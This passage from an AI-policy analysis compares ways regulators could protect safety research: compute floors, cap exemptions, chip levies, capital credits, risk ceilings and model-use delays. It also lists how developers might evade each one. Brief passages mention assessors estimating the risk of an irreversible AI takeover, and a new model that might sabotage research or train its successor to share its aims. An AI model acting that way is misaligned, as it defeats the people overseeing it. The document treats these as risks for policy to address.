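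### When safety research also advances capability

A regulator has to set a floor before it knows how much safety research will achieve, so Gan tested 13 versions of how that research might work. They differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to more capable models, and whether it also advances capability. He looked for the constant shares that would minimize the regulator's worst-case regret, meaning how much worse its choice could turn out than the one it would have made had it known which version was true.

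In the ten versions without spillover, risk was less than 0.3 percentage points higher when the regulator didn't know how productive safety research would be. More productive research lowers the risk but doesn't change what a floor costs customers. The regulator can therefore work out in advance which floors are affordable, and roughly the same floor is best however productive the research turns out to be.

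Spillover increased the added risk from the regulator's incomplete knowledge to as much as 5.9 points under the 11.5 percent limit. Gan assumes that five units of safety compute advance capability as much as one unit of capability research. Better models arrive sooner as a result, so customers lose less from a floor than the regulator expected. A regulator that knew this could have required more safety research without exceeding the limit. Most of the 5.9 points come from its failure to do so. With the same floor, spillover itself raises the risk only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

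Spillover would be a bigger problem under AI Futures Project's full proposal, because it leaves only 5 percent of compute for capability research. The group assumes that the 25 percent reserved for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent used for capability research. This is the same rate of spillover as in Gan's model, but here it would double the effective amount of capability research. If doubling research compute makes progress about 41 percent faster, as Gan assumes, a regulator who ignored spillover would badly underestimate the speed of development.

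Publishing the research could make this problem worse, because a capability gain that a safety team found by accident would reach every other developer, including any in a country without a floor. Gan's model has only one developer, so it doesn't include this effect. But publication would also help a regulator see how much spillover there was, and starting with a 5 percent floor would give the regulator time to find out before requiring more.

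The level of risk still depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Under the same constant floor, the chance of catastrophe is 31 percent if the research is 1.5 times as productive as in the baseline, and 97 percent if it is a quarter as productive. Learning how productive the research is may not change which floor a regulator should choose, but it could show that even the best floor is inadequate.

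### Would a floor protect slow research?

Gan's model includes only one kind of safety knowledge, so it can't show whether a safety floor would protect slow-payoff research. A developer could easily meet a floor with quick-payoff work. Suppose it uses 3 of its 100 units of compute for quick safety work and 1 for slow safety research. A 25 percent floor would require 21 more units for safety. If the developer used them all for quick work, it would obey the law without giving slow research any more compute. Slow research could also lose researchers to the new projects.

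The size of the increase would encourage this, because a developer can give its safety teams six times as many chips much faster than it can hire and train six times as many safety researchers. Large automated tests can use the chips immediately, while theoretical work may have little use for them, even when AI agents help. Developers also can't count a theorist's salary toward a compute floor.

The effect of a floor depends largely on what counts as safety research. The call by Bengio and colleagues covers interpretability and the oversight of more capable systems, but also tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse. If a floor also covered a developer's monitoring of its own models, that monitoring alone could meet it. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's figures, monitoring used 8 percent of a developer's compute, more than the 5 percent starting floor.

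The publication requirement might exclude some of this quick work. A company couldn't publish its monitoring records without exposing private data, and publishing the details of a misuse filter could help people evade it. Theorists, by contrast, often want to publish and would reveal few commercial secrets. But companies could still meet the minimum share of compute by running thousands of routine safety tests and publishing the results.

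AI Futures Project would also let developers meet the floor by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. This could be a better route for slow research, because a nonprofit isn't under pressure to release products. The nonprofit would still need money for staff, and some projects would need access to a developer's latest models as well as its chips.

A legal floor would at least avoid two weaknesses of OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team. The amount of safety compute would grow with the company's total, and if the regulator checked every month, the company couldn't put off providing most of it until the final year. To protect slow research specifically, the regulator could reserve part of the floor for projects unrelated to any model due for release in the next two years. But developers might then describe quick projects as slow ones, and auditors would have another difficult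 distinction to enforce.

The starting date may matter more than the size of the floor. In Gan's scenario, an eight-year project that began when AI first automated programming would finish more than six years too late, unless AI agents made the work much faster. By then, a developer would have good reason to put all its safety compute into quick work. A 5 percent floor introduced several years earlier could do more for slow research than a 25 percent floor introduced at that point.

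A low floor could also reduce safety spending at the most committed developers. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied an Indian law under which companies above a certain size must spend at least 2 percent of their profits on social causes or explain why they haven't. Companies that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their spending, but large companies that had been spending more reduced it. *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, from the Indian School of Business, suggests that companies found it harder to stand out through social spending once the law required it from others too. Higher compliance costs may also have discouraged them from spending more than the minimum.

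A developer that had chosen to use 8 percent of its compute for safety might cut that share to 5 percent if a rule set 5 percent as the minimum. It would still have commercial reasons to keep its misuse filters and pre-release tests, so most of the cut could fall on slow-payoff research.

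## Other designs: exemptions, levies, capital credits and limits on risk

A safety floor requires developers to do a minimum amount of safety work. A government could instead leave the amount to developers and make safety research cheaper or more valuable to them, or pay outsiders to do it. Except for small public research funds, no government has yet applied the designs below to frontier developers' safety budgets, so the examples illustrate incentives but don't predict the size of any effect.

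### Exempting safety research from a compute cap

The most direct way to protect safety research from a cap on total compute is to exempt it. The developer in the earlier example uses 60 units of compute for capability research, 10 for safety research and 30 for customers, and faces a cap of 80. With an exemption, it only has to cut the other 90 units to 80, so its safety teams can keep all their chips. In Jensen and colleagues' racing model, which has no customers, a cap with this exemption works like a cap on capability research, which left developers with most of their safety compute.

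An unlimited exemption would be easy to abuse. The developer could comply by relabelling 10 units of capability research as safety research, without changing the research itself. A regulator could exempt only the first 10 units, but relabelled work would then use up exempt units meant for real safety research.

A more cautious draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would grant exemptions case by case. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed, and further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could authorise exceptions for activities such as "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles and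 medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto any exception.

Some slow-payoff safety research would need no exception. Theorists could carry on as before. Interpretability researchers could still study existing models, although any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Small training experiments would also be free of oversight, since 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations.

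Researchers would have difficulty trying a new way of training large models to be honest, because the technique wouldn't be on the approved list until the technical body added it. If it also made models much more capable, it could fall under the treaty's separate restrictions on research into better training methods. The only safety work the treaty names as a candidate for exemption is evaluation, which is mostly quick-payoff work.

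Slow research might still gain more from this treaty than from a looser cap with a generous exemption, because the treaty would give it much more time. The restrictions could last for decades, and the suggested conditions for lifting them include a strong alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years. But an exemption from a compute limit provides no money, so somebody would have to pay for that research while developers were unable to sell more capable models.

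Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests making the restriction narrower from the start, so that it covers only training runs that are both very large and aimed at AI that could automate AI research or chip design, or help create other potentially catastrophic technologies. Most safety experiments would then be legal without an exemption. One commenter objected that it would be hard to clearly define AI that can do AI research. The article responds to this kind of worry by arguing that fraud laws work without defining every fraud in advance, and that only a handful of companies could afford such large runs. A model trained to do alignment research is a harder case for safety, since the same skills would probably let it do capability research too.

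### Leaving safety out of a spending trigger

Some proposed rules depend on how much a company spends on research. The sample wording for Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold counts what a developer spent on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend in the current one. If safety research counts toward the total, a company close to the threshold has a reason to cut that research.

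Suppose a developer plans to spend $960 million on capability research and $60 million on slow safety research, and that complying with the law would cost $30 million a year. If both kinds of research count, cutting $20 million from either would bring the total down to $1 billion and keep the company outside the law. The cut would save $50 million, including the cost of complying, so managers would make it unless the lost research was worth more than that to the company. They would cut the research they would miss least, which could easily be safety research, since many of its benefits go to people outside the company. If the law didn't count safety research, the developer's total would be $960 million, and it could double its safety budget without coming under the law.

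The sample wording already partly does this. It covers activity "intended to develop or train" models with broad abilities, which seems to exclude a project that only inspects a finished model. Work on training models to follow human intentions is harder to classify. A clear exclusion would settle the matter, but it would let a company with $1.02 billion of capability research escape the law by relabelling $20 million of it.

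Ball and Ramakrishnan mention another option, a trigger based only on compute spending. Salaries would not count, so a company could hire theorists without moving closer to the threshold, and nobody would have to decide which of them worked on safety. If an interpretability team needed many chips, that spending would still count.

Companies could also try to divide their research spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. With so few firms at the frontier, an attempt to split one up would also be obvious.

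An exclusion would do little for developers as far above the trigger as Anthropic, unless the legal burden grew with research spending. Suppose a law required $10 of capital for every $100 of research. A developer that could sell shares easily might pay a net 6 percent a year to hold that capital, or 60 cents for every $100 of safety research. A developer that had to take the capital from its own budget would need an extra $10 in the first year.

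Neither version distinguishes slow safety work from quick work. An exclusion removes a reason to cut safety research, but a developer could spend the protected money on quick work such as misuse filters.

### A levy on chips to pay for outside research

With a levy, individual companies would no longer decide whether to fund slow research. Gan notes that *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a 2025 paper by the economist Charles Jones, ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund safety research. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones calling the race between developers a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each company keeps racing because slowing down alone would change little. A levy on every developer would suit this situation because no company would fall behind by contributing.

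In Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk averaged about 8 percent of GDP when people cared only about their own generation, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The results vary widely because nobody knows how large the risk is or how much the spending would reduce it.

Even a small levy would be large compared with existing public funds. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects, enough for an average of £450,000 each. A 1 percent levy on Anthropic's compute spending alone would have raised about $90 million in the first half of 2026, roughly two and a half times the whole fund.

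The levy would also raise the cost of safety research that uses chips. If safety work took 4 percent of Anthropic's compute, it would have accounted for about $3.6 million of that $90 million. A refund could correct this but would bring back the problem of relabelling. Because the amount is so small, taxing all compute at the same low rate would be simpler.

Critics of compute taxes usually have much larger ones in mind. Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026) concedes to a critic, Brian Albrecht, that the blogger's proposed tax on AI hardware, meant to help pay for a safety net, would have significant economic costs. Economists expect these costs to grow roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a 1 percent levy should do far less damage than a tax meant to support displaced workers. But developers might avoid the levy by renting chips abroad, and a tax collected only when chips are sold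 would miss those they already own.

Public money could suit slow research because a public funder doesn't need a product to sell. In the cancer trials that Budish and his colleagues studied, long waits for results discouraged publicly funded researchers less than private ones. The timing of payment still matters. Forethought suggests that governments reward helpful AI capabilities with grants, prizes, or promises to buy a capability once it exists. Applied to safety research, a prize of 300 paid after eight years would be worth only about 50 today to a developer with a hurdle rate of 25 percent. A grant paid during the work avoids that discount, but the funder takes the risk that the research produces nothing useful.

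Outside funding might also lead developers to reduce their own slow research, if they expected a public fund to pay others to do it. That would be hard to detect because developers don't publish separate figures for such research. Outsiders also often lack access to the newest models, so the levy could work well for theory and less well for projects that need to examine an unreleased model, unless developers also had to provide access.

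### Capital credits for long commitments

A law requiring developers to hold capital could set a lower requirement for those that made binding promises to fund slow-payoff research. The closest precedent is the EU's capital charge for insurers' long-term shareholdings, which is 22 percent instead of the usual 39 percent or more.

The conditions in the 2019 rules were meant to ensure that an insurer would keep the shares. The insurer had to manage them separately from its other investments and hold them for more than five years on average. It also had to show that it could avoid forced sales of the shares for at least ten years, even in a crisis. An insurer that stopped meeting the conditions lost the lower charge for three years.

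A similar credit for AI developers would need a separate account for the research money, limits on taking the money back and a penalty for breaking the promise to fund the research. Suppose a developer must hold a $3 billion buffer and wants to guarantee $100 million a year to a safety programme for five years. If it locked the $500 million away without a credit, it would need $3.5 billion at the start. If the regulator counted the account toward the buffer, the developer would need only $3 billion at the start, and would top up the buffer as the researchers spent the money. The credit would make a binding promise cheaper, but the developer would still pay for all the research.

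A more generous credit might cut the required buffer by another $250 million. This would save a developer that could easily sell shares about $15 million a year, a modest reward for spending $100 million. A developer short of money would value the reduction much more, because it could use the $250 million immediately. Similarly, a lower capital charge made little difference to insurers with plenty of capital.

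An insurer that can wait out a fall in share prices faces less risk than one that might have to sell, which justifies a smaller buffer. The comparison with AI developers fails in this respect, because an interpretability project that may succeed in eight years doesn't make a disaster next year any less likely. By allowing a smaller buffer for such research, the regulator would give up some protection now in the hope of greater safety later. It would also have to decide whether victims of an accident could claim the money in the research account. A crisis might end the research if they could. Otherwise, the buffer would be smaller than it looked.

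Of the designs here, a capital credit comes closest to targeting slow research, because it rewards the length of a commitment. But a long commitment can still pay for quick work, such as a five-year contract for pre-release tests, so the rule would also have to exclude work tied to models due for release soon. A developer could also claim the credit for research it already planned to fund. Even then, the commitment would protect the research from cuts in a bad year.

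### A ceiling on risk

The designs described so far require somebody to decide what counts as safety research. A ceiling on risk would avoid this by limiting the danger a developer creates. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a set period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would combine their estimates and could require every company to stay below, for example, 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit would together create a risk of about 40 percent in 17 months. The group calls its example limit enormously high and contrasts it with the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, one in a billion per hour of flight.

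A developer could comply with the ceiling in whatever way lowered the risk estimate most. It might choose a safer but less efficient design, pay for more monitoring, or give a named person the power to withdraw a model that misbehaves. Because all of these can reduce risk soon, the AI Futures Project doubts that the ceiling would do enough for long-run safety research.

Gan's model of such a ceiling covers the same 18 months as his other models and limits the combined danger from all developers to about 5 percent a month. A developer going at full speed stays below that limit for the first 13 months. The danger then rises so fast that simply operating the final model, without any safety knowledge, would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. To meet the ceiling, safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes nearly three months even if the developer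 uses all its compute for safety, so the necessary research takes at least 17 months.

A farsighted developer would therefore start long before the ceiling affected it. In the cheapest plan of this type that Gan found, the developer does only safety research for seven and a half months. It then resumes development, devoting 40 percent of its compute to safety and 21 percent to capability research. The smaller capability share is enough to repeat the original pace because the developer's total compute has grown in the meantime. Customers lose about 4 percent of the value of their services over five years, but about half of the value of their services over the first two years.

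A developer with a high hurdle rate might ignore the ceiling until month 13 and then ask the government to relax it, and the government would be under pressure to agree. Gan again allows a delay of at most 12 months. A developer that slowed down whenever it reached the ceiling would be 25 months late if safety research were half as productive as he assumes, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive. Below 57 percent of the assumed productivity, no plan can stay under the ceiling without exceeding the 12-month delay.

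Gan notes that a limit on total risk over the whole period would control the chance of catastrophe more directly than a monthly ceiling. A ceiling of about 5 percent a month allows total risk to reach 77 percent over 30 months, although the plans he tested stay far below that. A total limit might also encourage more early research. Risk in the first month would count toward the limit, so a developer would benefit from reducing it even while the monthly figure was low.

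Neither limit would reward an eight-year project unless the limit took effect years before the dangerous period and developers expected it to last. Assessors could estimate the danger from models two or three generations ahead, which would give slow research some value today. But those estimates would be little better than guesses and easier for a company to dispute. AI Futures Project already expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe. It also warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

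### Delaying the use of new models

A rule could also bar companies from using new models in capability research for a time, such as the nine months in AI Futures Project's example. Companies could still sell their newest models, so the public would have them before the companies used them to speed up their own research. The delay would also postpone any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

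If safety research were exempt, the rule would give safety teams a temporary advantage. For nine months, a developer could use its best model for safety research and to serve customers, but not to build the next model. This would help slow projects that need a strong model to study, and theorists who use AI agents to check proofs.

Auditors would have to decide whether each use of a model was capability research, safety research or neither. To make this easier, AI Futures Project suggests confining all AI safety research to a reserved share of compute and requiring the company to publish the results. Anything outside that share would count as capability research. But the delay would then also apply to private safety research, including work a company couldn't publish without revealing how its models are built.

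A company could get around the nine-month delay by training an older model on a newer one's answers. It could also keep updating a model after its official completion date, so the law would have to specify which changes restart the delay.

Gan's results suggest that delays of this kind are riskier than a minimum share for safety research. He compares a longer delay of 21 months with a set of minimum shares that slows development just as much. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, about three times as much as the minimum shares would. The delay slows development mainly near the end, so people live with the most dangerous models for longer. Across ten other sets of assumptions, the delay's effect on the chance of catastrophe ranged from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36. The delay did best when late research was especially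 useful, for example because stronger models made safety research more productive. That would favour slow projects waiting for such models over those that could start now.

### Moving resources once a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that developers move resources out of automated AI research only once that research crosses a danger threshold. This fits its wider view that early measures should impose little burden or be useful even if the danger never appears, and should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

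For IFP, safety work includes both research on the models and preparations to make society more resilient, such as better defences against engineered viruses. IFP leaves open whether the government should influence how developers divide the freed resources between safety work and customers. Without such influence, most of the chips would probably go to paying customers, and slow research might get only some of the staff.

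A developer could also try to stay just below the threshold, or dispute the measurements. IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid progress, which would make such disputes easier to settle. For slow research, the late start is a larger problem, especially because researchers from capability teams will need time to learn the field. IFP's plan would therefore work better alongside a public fund that supported slow research beforehand.

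### The designs compared

| Design | Problem it addresses | How developers could get around it | Likely effect on slow and quick safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting safety research from a compute cap | A cap on total compute takes chips from safety teams | Relabel capability research as safety research | Protects both if they need chips; case-by-case exemptions may favour quick tests |
| Leaving safety out of a spending trigger | Companies near the trigger cut safety research to stay below it | Relabel research or split the company | Protects both; a trigger based only on compute spending helps theory most |
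| Levy that funds outside research | Companies under financial pressure neglect slow research | Rent chips abroad, or cut their own safety research in response | Can favour slow work, if grants last long enough and researchers get access to models |
| Capital credit for multi-year commitments | A capital rule makes long promises expensive | Claim credit for quick work under a long contract, or for research already planned | Favours slow work, if the rule excludes work tied to coming releases |
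| Monthly ceiling on risk | Limits on inputs ignore how dangerous the work is | Put pressure on assessors | Favours quick work, unless developers plan well ahead |
| Delay before new models can help capability research | New models speed up capability research before safety teams have studied them | Train older models on newer ones' answers | Helps slow work that needs strong models, if safety research is exempt |
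| Reallocation above a danger threshold | Permanent limits are costly while the risk is low | Stay just below the threshold, or move the chips to customers | Favours quick work, because the change comes late |
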